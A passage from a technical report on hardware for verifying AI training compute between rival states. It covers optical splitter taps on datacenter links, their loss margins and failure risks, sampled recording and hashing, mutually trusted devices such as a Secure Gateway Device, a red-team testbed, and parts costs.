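| 2 | 2.10 dB | 1.58 dB (feasible) | 1.34 dB (marginal) |
| 4 | 1.40 dB | 0.88 dB (marginal) | 0.64 dB (marginal) |

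Cankaya's summary describes all four cases as feasible, but three fall short of Cankaya's own threshold. Shortening the fibre to 100 metres adds only 0.16 dB of margin, which brings the 10% splitter with two connectors exactly to the threshold. If the connectors reflect more light than the standard assumes, the budget would drop to 2.7 dB and none of the four cases would be feasible. The worst would have only 0.34 dB left.

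The margin also depends on the quality of the splitter. Precision OT's *Test Access Point Datasheet* specifies that its 10% single-mode tap can add up to 1.2 dB of loss to the link. With four connectors, this would leave a margin of 0.2 dB.

But the standard describes the worst permitted case, the weakest acceptable transmitter paired with the least sensitive acceptable receiver. Real transceivers are usually much better. Corning tested several types of 400 Gb/s transceiver with taps that took half the light, which alone would use up the entire DR4 budget. Engineers then dimmed the light further until the error rate reached the limit that error correction can handle. All 13 links in the results had 4.3 to 9.1 dB to spare. Including the losses already on each link, the total loss they could tolerate was 10 to 15 dB. One receiver made no errors at −11 dBm, less than a third of the light that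 the standard requires.

Corning, which sells taps, tested a few modules in a laboratory at half their rated distance. Its results still make it likely that a typical single-mode link would keep working with a 5% or 10% splitter. But a large cluster contains many links that are worse than typical.

### Weak links in a large fleet

Meta monitors its transceivers throughout their working lives. John, He and colleagues write in *Production Monitoring of Optics in Meta Datacenters* that a single failed link has increasingly severe consequences when many chips train a model together. Cankaya reports their measurements of the lowest power each link received over a day. These varied widely, with a long tail of weak links extending below −8 dBm.

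Splitters reduce the light reaching the receiver on every tapped link. Most links have enough light to tolerate the loss, but those already close to their limit begin to make errors or drop out. Lasers also dim with age, so a link that works when the splitter is installed may fail a few years later. Cankaya therefore expects even 0.5 dB of extra loss to raise the failure rate measurably, and prefers splitters that divert only 5% of the light where that is enough for the recorder.

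One of Google's TPU clusters has about a million optical links, of which 0.004% fail on a typical day, according to Converge Digest's *PECC Summit*. That is about 40 failures a day. Even if only one link in a thousand had less light to spare than the splitter takes, installing taps on every link would break 1,000 of them, as many as normally fail in 25 days.

Brief interruptions, known as *link flaps*, are far more common than lasting failures. *Ordered Chaos* (2026) reports between 5,000 and 60,000 incidents per day in production AI clusters. *SHIFT* (2025) cites data from Alibaba, which attributes 6.7% of its training failures to optics.

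How much harm extra flaps would do depends on the network. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (2026) describes a network design that spreads traffic over many paths. OpenAI used it for a training job on 50,000 GPUs. The clusters had many network failures, but very few stopped a job or slowed it significantly. The main exception was when the transceiver on a server's network card flapped, because the card then lost all its connections at once. Splitters on links between switches would therefore put training at less risk than splitters on links to the servers, at least in a network of this kind.

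Adding splitters to a finished network means disconnecting or cutting thousands of fibres, which could cause new faults. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (2026) notes that in newly built data centres, dust on optical connectors can make links drop out repeatedly, have high error rates or never start. But many transceivers report how much light they receive, so the operator could find and repair the weakest links beforehand. Leaving those links untapped instead would give a Prover paths for hidden traffic.

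### Multimode and two-way fibres

Many shorter links use *multimode fibre*, whose core is about 50 micrometres wide, compared with 9 for single-mode fibre. Light can take paths of different lengths through the wider core, so the pulses spread and overlap as they travel. This limits 400 Gb/s multimode links to about 100 metres, but data centres use them because their lasers are cheaper.

A 2014 contribution to the IEEE 802.3 standards group gives a loss budget of 1.85 dB for 100 metres of multimode fibre, including 1.5 dB for connectors. By Cankaya's figures, four connectors and 100 metres of fibre lose 1.7 dB, which leaves only 0.15 dB for a 5% splitter that adds 0.52 dB of loss. With two connectors and the splitter, the margin is 0.33 dB over 100 metres and 0.54 dB over 30 metres. Cankaya lists a 5% splitter with direct cabling as feasible, but the 0.54 dB is barely marginal.

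Multimode transceivers may also perform better than the standard requires. Corning tested three units of one 100 Gb/s model with a tap that took half the light, and each could tolerate at least another 4.7 dB of loss. The tests used 50 metres of fibre and 50 Gb/s per signal, which is the rate per fibre in an older type of 400 Gb/s multimode link. Newer types carry more per fibre. Amplifying the diverted light is also a problem, because Cankaya knows of no amplifier for fast signals at the 850-nanometre wavelength that multimode links use.

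Google's TPU pods use single-mode fibre, but send light in both directions through the same strand at the same wavelengths. A *circulator* at each end separates incoming from outgoing light. This halves the number of fibres and of ports on the *optical circuit switches*, which use tiny mirrors to steer light from one fibre to another. *Mission Apollo* (Urata, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives a typical loss of less than 2 dB for Google's switch. Circulators add another 2 to 4 dB, according to *On the Design of Physical Topology in OCS-based Clusters* (2024). Together, the switch and circulators can lose up to twice the DR4 budget.

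Google compensates with custom transceivers. *Lightwave Fabrics* (Liu, Urata and colleagues, 2023) describes signal processing that improves the receiver's sensitivity by more than 1 dB and an error-correcting code that adds 1.6 dB. In a pod of 4,096 chips, error rates were about a hundredth of the permitted limit. Google's links can therefore tolerate some extra loss, but the measurements don't show how many decibels a tap could add.

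Reflections are also more harmful on two-way fibres like Google's, because the reflected light mixes with the incoming signal, whereas in an ordinary fibre it returns to the transmitter. Google requires its switches to reflect no more than about one part in 6,300 of the light. Precision OT promises no more than one part in 100,000 for its single-mode taps, some of which it makes for two-way fibres. A well-made splitter should therefore meet Google's requirement, and the loss of light is probably a bigger obstacle than reflections.

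Google could replace its transceivers with ordinary ones, but would then need twice as many switch ports for the same number of links. Other companies may also adopt two-way fibres. The American start-up Lightmatter announced a link with 16 wavelengths on a single two-way fibre, according to *Lightmatter claims first 16-wavelength bidirectional link on single-mode fiber* (2025).

### Whether the recorder gets enough light

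A 400 Gb/s transceiver typically sends between 0 and 3 dBm into each fibre. A 10% splitter passes about −10 to −7 dBm to the recorder, and a 5% splitter about −13 to −10 dBm. Whether that is enough depends on the rate of light pulses, measured in *gigabaud* (billions per second), because shorter pulses contain less light and a faster receiver picks up more noise. Four fibres at 56 gigabaud carry 400 Gb/s, and four at 112 gigabaud carry 800 Gb/s.

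The best ordinary photodiode receivers Cankaya found need −9.7 dBm at 56 gigabaud and −4.8 dBm at 112 gigabaud. *Avalanche photodiodes*, which multiply the signal inside the detector, are more sensitive. A commercial transceiver with this kind of detector works at about 53 gigabaud with −12.1 dBm. The differences from the diverted power are:

| Share of light diverted | 56 gigabaud, ordinary photodiode | 53 gigabaud, avalanche photodiode | 112 gigabaud, ordinary photodiode |
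|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −3.3 to −0.3 dB | −0.9 to +2.1 dB | −8.2 to −5.2 dB |
| 10% | −0.3 to +2.7 dB | +2.1 to +5.1 dB | −5.2 to −2.2 dB |

A negative number means the recorder gets too little light. At 56 gigabaud, an ordinary photodiode works with most transmitters if the splitter diverts 10% of the light, and an avalanche photodiode works with many even at 5%. At 112 gigabaud, Cankaya considers amplification mandatory. Without amplification, the splitter would have to divert about a third of the light from a 0 dBm transmitter, which would use up nearly all of the 2.1 dB margin in the two-connector example.

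These figures assume that the diverted light goes straight to a receiver. In Cankaya's design for scale-out links, it first passes through an optical switch. Switches with moving mirrors lose up to 3 dB, according to Urata and colleagues' comparison. This loss would lower the range for an ordinary photodiode and a 10% splitter to between −3.3 and −0.3 dB, so the recorder would need an avalanche photodiode or an amplifier even at 56 gigabaud. An amplifier placed after the switch could serve every link in turn, but it would add noise to a weak signal. Cankaya lists this noise as an unresolved problem.

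Diverting half the light, as in Corning's tests, would give the recorder plenty of light at 56 gigabaud, but the operator would have to trust that its transceivers perform far better than the standard guarantees. A splitter that diverts less light would put the live link at less risk but require the Verifier to build a more sensitive recorder.

### Recording one link at a time

The 256 scale-out links of a 256-GPU unit carry too much data for full recording. Their total capacity is

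256 links × 400 Gb/s × 2 directions = 204.8 Tb/s

Cankaya proposes putting a permanent splitter on every link and sending the diverted light to an optical switch, which connects one randomly chosen link at a time to the recorder. The splitters work the same way whether or not the recorder is connected, so the Prover cannot tell in advance which traffic the Verifier will record.

Recording 0.01% of the capacity produces

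204.8 Tb/s × 0.0001 ≈ 20 Gb/s

on average, which one FPGA can hash. The data arrive in bursts at the full speed of the link, however. Suppose each recording lasts 10 milliseconds and covers one direction of one link. It contains 0.5 gigabytes, which the recorder has to hold in a buffer. About five recordings per second would reach the target rate, and each direction of each link would come up once every 100 seconds on average.

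Commercial optical switches take 10 to 20 milliseconds to change connections, according to Urata and colleagues, and the receiver then has to adjust to the new signal. Five changes and five recordings would take at most 150 milliseconds of each second, so the switch is fast enough if the receiver adjusts quickly.

DR4 links complicate this design because each transceiver spreads its data over four fibres in each direction, and a recorder connected to only one would receive fragments. The 256 links have 2,048 fibres, each with its own splitter, and the switching equipment has to connect four at once. Cankaya's estimate includes a single switch with 256 inputs and lists this spreading as unresolved. FR4 transceivers send four wavelengths through one fibre in each direction, which reduces the number of fibres to 512. Their receivers also work with 1.4 dB less light than the DR4 standard requires,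 according to specifications from the network company Juniper.

Even sparse sampling can detect repeated communication. In the earlier example of low-communication training, racks exchanged 1 TB after every 83 minutes of computing. Suppose a hidden run sends the same amount on the same schedule over tapped scale-out links at full speed. The recorder would capture part of about one exchange in five. With 17 exchanges per day, it would have about a 97% chance of capturing part of at least one each day. Ordinary training, which exchanges similar amounts every few seconds, would be detected within minutes.

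The Verifier still has to identify the data it recorded. Cankaya would require every transfer to carry a label giving the job, training step, model layer and kind of data. The trusted cluster could then rerun the relevant part of the declared job and compare the results with the recorded data. If the Prover labelled a hidden run's gradients as those of a declared run, they wouldn't match the gradients from the rerun.

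Storage limits the sampling rate, because the taps may have to keep the sampled data instead of hashes. At a rate of 0.01%, one busy unit would fill about 220 TB per day, or eight 28-terabyte drives. A rate a hundred times lower would need 2.2 TB per day, but the chance of capturing the low-communication run would drop to about 65% over a month. Deleting samples soon after checking them would free storage for a higher rate, provided the trusted cluster could check them fast enough.

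### How newer optics would change tapping

The range of multimode fibre shrinks as links get faster, and Cankaya reports that standards bodies are focusing on single-mode fibre for 1.6 Tb/s links. Future networks should therefore contain more fibres that a splitter can tap. In existing networks, the operator could replace the multimode fibre and transceivers on just one layer of switches that all the relevant traffic crosses.

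The same change brings faster pulses, which make the diverted light harder to read. An IEEE group is already preparing for 400 Gb/s on each fibre, twice the rate at 112 gigabaud. In *Building Toward a Baseline*, Welch, Parthasarthy and colleagues (2026) expect receivers to become about 3 dB less sensitive. They propose making transmitters 1.5 dB stronger and relaxing the receiver specification by the other 1.5 dB. The live link would then keep roughly the same budget, but a recorder behind a splitter would have about 1.5 dB less margin. They also list the loss budget for AI networks as an open question, so governments that want room for taps could still ask for the standard to include it.

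*Co-packaged optics* move the parts that produce and detect light from a removable module into the same package as the switch chip. The fibres still leave the package, so a technician can splice in a splitter, but the operator could no longer swap a transceiver for one that suits a tap better. Cankaya also suggests placing a small electronic device between the transceiver and its socket. It would copy the signal before it becomes light, so the link budget would not limit it, but co-packaged optics would remove the socket it needs.

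Co-packaged optics could make links more reliable. In tests at Meta, they went about five times longer between failures than removable modules, though one failure might disable several ports, according to Converge Digest's *PECC Summit* (2025). The chipmaker Broadcom reported a million port-hours at Meta without a link flap, according to Converge Digest's *Broadcom Validates 1M Flap-Free CPO Port Hours in Meta Testing*. If these results hold in large clusters, the operator would have fewer marginal links, although a splitter would still weaken the signal on every link it tapped.

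Co-packaged optics might also replace copper in scale-up links, where passive taps are currently impossible. *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter. Status and Perspectives* (2026) considers designs that use many slow channels and low-power lasers instead of a few fast channels. Slower signals are easier to detect, but each channel would carry less light to split between the receiver and the tap, and the Verifier would have to tap far more channels.

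### What to test

A bench test can settle much of this with parts already on the market. A good starting point is Corning's method, which adds loss to a link until errors reach the limit, then repeats the process with the splitter in place. The test should use 5% and 10% splitters, four connectors, and transceivers from several makers, including old ones and the weakest the operator can find. It should also measure how long the receiver takes to adjust after each change of link, and the recorder's error rate after the light passes through the splitter, the optical switch and any amplifier. For DR4, the recorder has to reassemble complete packets from all four fibres.

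Testing whether taps make failures more common takes far more links than fit on a bench. At Google's failure rate of 0.004% per link per day, 2,500 links would have about 10 failures in 100 days. If taps doubled the rate, there would be about 20, which would usually be enough to detect the difference. A test of that size should be run in a working cluster, where flaps would provide earlier evidence because they are much more frequent than failures.

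## Making the devices acceptable to both sides

A tap that passed all of these tests could still be unacceptable to two rival states, because the tests don't cover deliberate subversion. The Verifier's tap would sit inside the Prover's building, on fibres that carry model weights and customers' prompts. The Prover would worry that the tap contained hidden functions for espionage or sabotage, and the Verifier would worry that the Prover might alter the tap, feed it false traffic or run a cable around it.

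Baker and colleagues suggest keeping monitoring devices off the internet. A disconnected device can't easily send stolen data to the Verifier, and the Verifier can't easily send a sabotage command to thousands of devices at once. But a tap has to report its hashes, so it needs at least one outgoing link, and the Prover needs to know that the link carries nothing else.

Cankaya's system overview of June 2026 assumes that each side would cheat only if it expected to stay hidden, so the defender needs to catch only one attempt. Cheating is no longer worthwhile once the probability of detection, multiplied by the loss from getting caught, exceeds the expected gain. This lowers the standard the devices have to meet, though perhaps not by much, since a Prover could practise on a copy of the equipment and use only the methods that proved reliable. The attack would also have to produce plausible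 false hashes, because the Verifier would notice if a tap stopped sending them.

### Chips that both sides trust

The two sides could jointly approve a single device. Baker and colleagues propose that all parties use the same design, which should be public, as simple as possible and perhaps jointly developed. The Prover would scan the delivered devices, take a random sample apart, and oversee manufacturing and assembly to make sure nobody had added anything. The Verifier could vet the devices in the same way or buy them from suppliers it trusts.

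Technicians take a chip apart by removing its layers one at a time and imaging each under an electron microscope. They then reconstruct the circuit from the images and compare it with the published design. The chip industry already uses such methods to investigate faults and settle disputes over intellectual property. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, but laboratories could save time by stripping several copies to different depths in parallel. However, Baker and colleagues describe matching a scanned layout to its design as an open research problem.

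This inspection destroys the chip, so it can cover only a sample. Sampling works well when there are many devices and the cheating is widespread. If 1% of 100,000 taps contain a spying function, taking 300 apart gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. But the edge of a large site needs only about 150 taps, and a single altered one might be enough to cheat. Taking apart 15 of the 150 would give only a 10% chance of finding it. Repeating this every month for a year would raise the chance to 72%, but would use up 180 taps.

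Inspection may also miss some alterations. Cankaya cites researchers who sabotaged chips by changing the distribution of dopants, the impurities that control how a transistor conducts. They added no circuits and left the layout unchanged, so the sabotage was nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Baker and colleagues are more hopeful, and cite work suggesting that selectively removing a chip's layers might reveal some malicious analog circuits.

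Overseeing manufacture can help, but it has to begin early. Hidden malicious circuits are mainly a risk during early design and manufacturing, according to *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST. Observers who arrived only for the installation would therefore be too late. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews the available checks and finds that none is sufficient alone. It proposes combining several, with neutral third parties carrying out the verification.

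Nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides trust, and according to Cankaya they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. One system, CIVET, ran jointly developed software on simple hardware to analyse radiation from a warhead, and showed inspectors only whether the warhead had passed. Another, TRIS, used custom hardware to analyse a compressed radiation spectrum.

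A network tap is more complicated than either, because its receiver needs a sophisticated signal processor just to turn light into bits. Cankaya therefore recommends that researchers give very low priority to developing general-purpose processors or AI chips that two rival states could both trust. The Hardware AI Governance Lab at Oxford planned to publish its first hardware design profile in late 2026 and hopes to support prototypes later.

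### Separate chips and shared glass

Alternatively, each side could trust only its own chips and check the other side's from outside. Cankaya's system already does this for the tap's hashes. A splitter copies them to the Prover, which recomputes them, so any other output would show up as a mismatch.

The comparison detects a leak but doesn't prevent it. A dishonest tap could send 32 bytes of stolen data in place of a hash, and the data might reach the Verifier before the Prover noticed. Thirty-two bytes is a negligible part of a model, but enough for an encryption key. The Prover could prevent such a leak by checking each hash before passing it to the Verifier.

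The tap might also hide a message in the timing or physical properties of the light. To remove any such message, the Prover converts the signal to electrical form and retransmits it with its own laser. The Prover could change the hashes during this step, so another splitter returns a copy of the outgoing signal to the Verifier's tap for comparison.

With this arrangement, the two sides need to agree only on parts that contain no logic, such as splitters, one-way optical components and enclosures. Cankaya suggests making the optical parts easy to swap, so that either side can remove one at a moment's notice and take it to a laboratory.

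Every other part is still suspect. Under Cankaya's rule, a party should distrust any chip it did not make and assemble at home, even after inspecting it. Few countries can make fast FPGAs and optical receivers at home, and Cankaya estimates that securing the supply of such receivers takes years even when only one side has to trust them. Separate chips therefore avoid the problem of mutual trust but only part of the supply problem. As a partial solution, Cankaya proposes that several simple taps from different supply chains hash the same traffic, so that an attacker would have to compromise all of them at once.

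### The Secure Gateway Device

In April 2026, Cankaya and colleagues published a design that applies this approach to the edge of a data centre. Their Secure Gateway Device sits just inside the point where the building decrypts incoming traffic. All traffic entering or leaving passes through this device or one of several working in parallel.

The device first needs random numbers. Some fields in packet headers have to be unpredictable, because an outsider who could guess them might take over a connection. If one side chose these numbers alone, it could use them to carry a hidden message, so each side installs its own generator. Both generators commit to a number before either number is revealed, and the device combines the two bit by bit. The result is random as long as at least one generator's number is random. The generators prepare the numbers in bulk, so this doesn't delay packets.

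The next part, called an *active warden*, writes the numbers into the headers, sets unused fields to fixed values and sends the packets on a regular schedule. Both generators receive a copy of its output through splitters and check that it used the agreed numbers in the agreed order.

A hash processor then computes one hash for each group of packets and sends it towards the Verifier on a dedicated fibre. The Prover's *re-timing stage* on that fibre forwards the hashes with its own timing. Splitters let the Prover check the hash processor and let the hash processor check the re-timing stage. Both sides record when the hashes reach them, so the device doesn't have to send timestamps.

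| Part | Who has to trust it | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Splitters and one-way optical parts | Both sides, after inspection | On the market |
| Random-number generators | Each side trusts its own | Established method, specified for this device |
| Active warden | Neither side, since both check its output | Built by others for a single owner; this version exists only as a slow simulation |
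| Hash processor | The Verifier | Hashing circuits exist; the complete processor is only specified |
| Re-timing stage | The Prover | Similar devices exist; this one is only specified |

Hashes alone might still reveal something to the Verifier. Nobody can reverse a hash, but anyone can hash a guess and see whether it matches. If each hash covered a single token in a standard message, the Verifier could hash all 200,000 or so tokens in a model's vocabulary and read the answer from a list. For longer texts, Cankaya and colleagues assume a machine as fast as a Bitcoin-mining chip, which could test 5.2 × 10²⁰ guesses in a month. With 1,000 plausible choices for each token, it could work through sequences of up to

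log₁₀₀₀(5.2 × 10²⁰) ≈ 6.9 tokens

Cankaya and colleagues suggest putting at least ten tokens in each message. The same machine would then need about 160 million years. Stock phrases would still be easier to guess, so their other suggestion, one hash for every 100 packets, looks safer. Messages containing identifiers or exact times that the Verifier doesn't know would also be much harder to guess.

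Cankaya and colleagues propose a first demonstration with one AI server, one gateway and one server to check the records. Specialists in computer and physical security would then attack the setup.

The design still has no secure way for the hash processor to warn the Verifier if it detects that the Prover has altered a hash, because the processor's only fibre out of the building passes through the Prover's equipment. Cankaya lists a secure alarm channel as an open question. One suggestion is for the taps to sign a running summary of all their hashes, so that the Verifier could tell if any were missing.

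### Computers that check the records

The trusted cluster, which reruns samples of the declared work, is harder to make acceptable than a tap because it has to run changeable software on readable prompts and model weights. Cankaya would tolerate some hidden communication between the Prover and its own AI servers, but warns that even a few bits leaking from the cluster to the Verifier could matter.

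Cankaya proposes installing three small sets of computers in the Prover's building, one trusted by the Prover, one by the Verifier and one by a third party. Splitters give all three the same data. Nothing leaves until their results agree, and a disagreement starts an investigation. The three sets need different hardware and software, or one flaw could affect them all.

None of the three parties could fully secure an AI chip, so each would pair an ordinary one with a much simpler controller. The controller gives the AI chip the inputs of a declared computation but withholds the Prover's claimed result, so the chip cannot simply return the expected answer. The controller then compares the two results itself. Cankaya points to a research prototype called TrustGuard, in which a small FPGA rechecks a processor's arithmetic before releasing any output. The FPGA's design is only 3,543 lines long,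 short enough that researchers could plausibly prove it correct. But TrustGuard relies on a single trusted checker, so it does not test the agreement between rivals that Cankaya's system needs.

In Baker and colleagues' simpler version, the Verifier runs the computers and the Prover controls the room around them, blocking radio signals and unauthorised cables and searching people as they leave. The Verifier still needs secure software. Linux has millions of lines of code, and people have found over 1,000 vulnerabilities in it in recent years. But much smaller programs can keep different tasks on a computer separate, and a security expert told Baker and colleagues that one of these would be suitable even for high-stakes uses after extensive auditing.

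### Seals, cameras and inspections

Checking a tap's output cannot reveal a cable that bypasses the tap. Cankaya therefore assumes continuous monitoring of the people who enter the building, the equipment they touch, the taps' cabling and the perimeter. Sensors would listen for suspicious radio signals and sounds, and would send the Verifier only an alarm. Inspectors would check a random sample of the optical parts, seals and sensors, and confirm who made each device.

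The Prover also has to guard against the inspectors. In nuclear arms control, the host's representatives accompany inspectors at all times, and Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same here. Cankaya adds that the Prover could require teams of people from different backgrounds who watch one another.

Many of the physical safeguards are ordinary products, including cameras, seals and locks. Companies also sell *hardware security modules*, small computers that protect encryption keys, often inside a case that detects intrusion. Baker and colleagues mention open-source versions, but note that such devices have a poor security record. Cankaya considers seals a useful extra layer, but doubts that unguarded seals will withstand a highly capable state any time soon.

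Enclosures for whole AI servers are less mature, and Baker and colleagues list designing and manufacturing them as an open task. TamperSec is developing enclosures intended to prevent even nanometre-scale changes to AI chips. A recruitment notice posted by jonathan h sought an engineer for hardware design and prototyping, which suggests the product was still in development at the time.

Governments have long-established standards for rooms that hold secret information. Manufacturers already sell filters that stop signals escaping from such rooms along power cables, but they make few of them and do most of the assembly and testing by hand. These rooms protect an owner's secrets from outsiders, whereas a Verifier has to stop the owner from secretly communicating with its own machines. Cankaya thinks this allows a lower standard, because a small leak would do little harm, but nobody has yet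 designed filters and enclosures to that standard for mass production.

### Lucid Computing's testbed

The security of these systems is largely untested. In a review of the field cited by Lucid Computing, Amodo Design rated the installation of taps, physical security and audits as not on track, and found that no one had begun trying to break systems that rerun declared work.

Lucid Computing plans to have specialists attack a complete system at a government-funded research institute in Europe. The system will cover sixteen H100 GPUs in two servers, which will keep running the institute's normal work. It is meant to determine where the chips are, how the operator uses them and which model they have loaded. In each server, the company's management module, which signs power readings, will also start before the rest of the machine and check its firmware. A programmable network card and a traffic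 limiter will measure and restrict communication. Another computer will compare all the evidence with the operator's declaration and issue a signed receipt.

The institute will plan the attacks without showing Lucid Computing the plan in advance. The attackers will try to replace firmware, fake power readings, get around the network limits and tamper with the hardware. Both sides will agree on publication rules before testing begins, so that failures are made public too. To pass, the system must detect when GPUs are moved and when traffic exceeds the permitted level, and Lucid Computing must fix every serious vulnerability the attackers find.

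Lucid Computing expects the project to take 18 months. It plans to deliver the working sixteen-GPU system, prototypes of the management module and network card, vulnerability reports, installation instructions and an open reference design. These would be useful even if the system failed, because other developers could see which attacks worked.

Lucid Computing itself says the result will be "not a treaty-grade verification stack". Nobody has worked out how to scale it from two servers to 100,000 chips, and the company expects the hardest parts to be the number of devices and ensuring that they are properly installed. The system also relies on security features built into the processors to identify the loaded model, and a rival state may not trust those features. It records measurements of the traffic but not its contents, so it will not test the complete record of hashes on which the Secure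 Gateway Device depends. Finally, the institute has agreed to cooperate, whereas a hostile state could spend years attacking devices in a building it controls.

### What needs engineering and what needs procedure

A fast processor that two rival states both trust would require new research as well as engineering, because there is no accepted way to prove that a complex chip contains nothing malicious. Separate chips require more ordinary engineering. Engineers still have to combine the hashing circuits into a finished tap, build an active warden that contains no software, provide a secure alarm channel, and design filters and enclosures that factories can make in large numbers. The computers that check the records need similar work, and specialists then have to test all of it by attacking it.

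Guards, escorts and inspections depend mainly on procedure. The two sides would have to agree on who may enter, how many devices inspectors may remove, which suppliers each side may use and how quickly the Prover must answer a challenge. Installation also requires engineering work, since Cankaya has not yet worked out how to fit the taps securely or power them.

The two sides would also have to agree on how to handle hardware faults. Cankaya and colleagues estimate from Meta's experience of training a model on 16,384 GPUs that a cluster of 200,000 GPUs would have about 96 unexpected hardware failures per day, so a treaty could not treat each one as a violation. But someone could deliberately cause faults in the checking computers to leak information to the Verifier, one bit per fault, so the Prover would want to limit how many faults it has to accept. Cankaya proposes a fixed sequence of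 steps, each requiring more disclosure than the last, that ends with a finding of either error or malice. Negotiators could write those steps now, but they could not set the limit until engineers had measured how often the equipment fails without tampering.

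## What the devices would cost

A device that two rivals both accept will cost more than its parts, but the parts are the easiest portion to price. Cankaya bases a parts budget on Colossus 1, xAI's 200,000-GPU site, which the research group Epoch AI values at about $9.3 billion:

$9.3 billion ÷ 200,000 GPUs = $46,500 per GPU

$46,500 × 256 GPUs ≈ $12 million per unit

If two thirds of this is for hardware, the hardware costs about $31,000 per GPU. The 1% target for monitoring is then $310 per GPU, and the 5% target is $1,550.

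Other prices suggest that these allowances are slightly low. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for IT hardware. At 10.2 kW per eight-GPU server, 200,000 GPUs draw 255 MW, so the site would cost about $11.2 billion. Newer hardware costs more per GPU. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports an estimate by the brokerage Bernstein of $5.9 million for a 72-GPU GB200 rack, including $3.4 million for computing hardware, or about $47,000 per GPU. An eight-GPU DGX H200 server costs about $450,000, or $56,000 per GPU, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?*, though large buyers probably pay less. Monitoring is a smaller share of the cost when chips are more expensive.

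### Edge taps

With the hundredfold allowance for other traffic, the edge of the site needs taps for 150 links:

300 transceivers × $450 + 150 FPGAs × $5,000 = $885,000

That is about 0.01% of the site's cost, or $4.43 per GPU. Without the allowance, two links could carry all the text traffic, and the parts for the site would cost $11,800.

The transceiver price is realistic for an ordinary buyer. EdgeOptic's *400GBASE-DR4 QSFP-DD Compatible Transceiver* lists one at 349.85 before tax, apparently in euros, or about $405 at an assumed $1.16 to the euro. A buyer with stricter rules on where parts come from may pay much more. Wamatek's *AddOn MSA and TAA 400GBase-FR4 QSFP-DD Transceiver* lists, for $1,328, an FR4 module that complies with the Trade Agreements Act, a US law on the origin of goods the government buys. At that price, the edge taps would still cost less than $6 per GPU.

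The Secure Gateway Device would need more processors, because it adds an active warden, a re-timing stage and two random-number generators to the hash processor. Using four FPGAs per link, which is a rough assumption, would raise the total to $3.1 million, or $16 per GPU.

### Scale-out and storage taps

To sample the scale-out links, Cankaya budgets $10,000 to $15,000 for an optical switch with 256 inputs and $5,000 for an FPGA. With amplifiers and smaller parts, the total comes to about $25,000 per unit. That is 0.2% of the unit's cost, or $98 per GPU.

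Giving each of the unit's 2,048 DR4 fibres its own input would take eight such switches and raise the total to between $95,000 and $130,000. FR4 transceivers use only two fibres per link, but a unit would need 512 of them, so replacing working DR4 modules would save money only if each FR4 cost less than about $175. Each unit would also need 2,048 splitters, so every dollar in the price of a splitter adds $8 per GPU, though Cankaya treats their cost as trivial.

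For the storage network, Cankaya's parts list gives:

3 to 6 FPGAs × $5,000 = $15,000 to $30,000

64 optical receivers = $20,000 to $30,000

Total = $35,000 to $60,000 per unit

The devices would cost $137 to $234 per GPU, or 0.3 to 0.5% of the unit's cost. Cankaya's main text gives the same percentages, but the appendix gives 0.6 to 0.75%. That would be $72,000 to $90,000, which the parts list does not support. The higher range probably applies to networks that need new transceivers. Replacing 64 twin transceivers at $585 each adds about $40,000, bringing the total to between $75,000 and $100,000, or 0.6 to 0.8%.

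Even the corrected figure may be too low. Sixty-four receivers at 400 Gb/s can take in 25.6 Tb/s, the storage network's capacity in one direction. Covering both directions at full speed would require another 64 receivers, at $78 to $117 per GPU.

Taps deeper inside a unit cost more if the links use multimode fibre. At the same $585 each, 256 twin transceivers would cost about $150,000. With the sampling equipment, this comes to 1.5% of the unit's cost, the top of Cankaya's range for scale-out taps. Cankaya estimates that choosing single-mode fibre from the start would add only about 0.1%. Catalogue prices suggest a larger increase. EdgeOptic's *400G QSFP-DD* lists a multimode transceiver at €228, about €122 less than the single-mode one, or roughly $72,000 (0.6%) for 512 transceivers.

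### Power meters

Electricity meters for the building and byte counters in network cards already exist, so using them adds almost nothing to the parts bill. Independent meters closer to the chips are an extra purchase. The prices in this table are assumptions, not suppliers' quotations, and the last column shows how much each meter could cost before meters alone used up the 1% allowance:

| Position | Meters per unit | Assumed price | Cost per GPU | Price that uses up 1% |
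|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rack, with eight servers each | 4 | $2,000 | $31 | $20,000 |
| Server | 32 | $500 | $63 | $2,500 |
| Chip | 256 | $100 | $100 | $310 |

Rack meters could exceed their estimated cost by far the most and still fit within the 1% allowance. For server meters, a rough ceiling is the $3,500 in parts for the Stanford team's power-smoothing prototype, which handles about one server's load and does more than measure it. Chip sensors are the most doubtful, because the assumed $100 excludes any redesign of the server. If the redesign added more than $210 per chip, the sensors would use up the whole allowance.

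### The parts together

A system with taps at all three network levels and a meter on every rack would cost:

| Parts | Per 256-GPU unit | Per GPU | Whole site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge taps | $1,100 | $4 | $0.9 million |
| Scale-out sampling | $25,000 | $98 | $20 million |
| Storage taps | $35,000–60,000 | $137–234 | $27–47 million |
| Rack meters (assumed price) | $8,000 | $31 | $6 million |
| Total | $69,000–94,000 | $270–368 | $54–74 million |
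| Total with new storage transceivers | $109,000–134,000 | $426–524 | $85–105 million |

The basic system costs 0.9 to 1.2% as much as the hardware it monitors, and new storage transceivers raise this to between 1.4 and 1.7%. Cankaya's percentages look lower partly because they are the taps' share of the cost of the whole data centre, including land, power and cooling. Measured that way, the basic system costs 0.6 to 0.8%.

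The total depends more on how many parts each unit needs than on their prices:

| Change in assumption | Added cost per GPU |
|---|---|
| Enough FPGAs to hash all storage links at full speed | $430–860 |
| A switch input for every DR4 fibre | $270–410 |
| New storage transceivers | $156 |
| FPGAs at twice the price | $82–141 |
| Storage receivers for both directions | $78–117 |
| Optical parts 50% more expensive | $60–90 |

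The cost would rise most if the operator refused to stagger its use of the storage links, because each unit would then need 25 to 50 FPGAs instead of three to six. Full-speed hashing, an input for every fibre and new storage transceivers would together raise the cost of parts to between $1,130 and $1,790 per GPU. That is 3.6 to 5.8% of the hardware cost, so the parts alone could exceed the 5% target.

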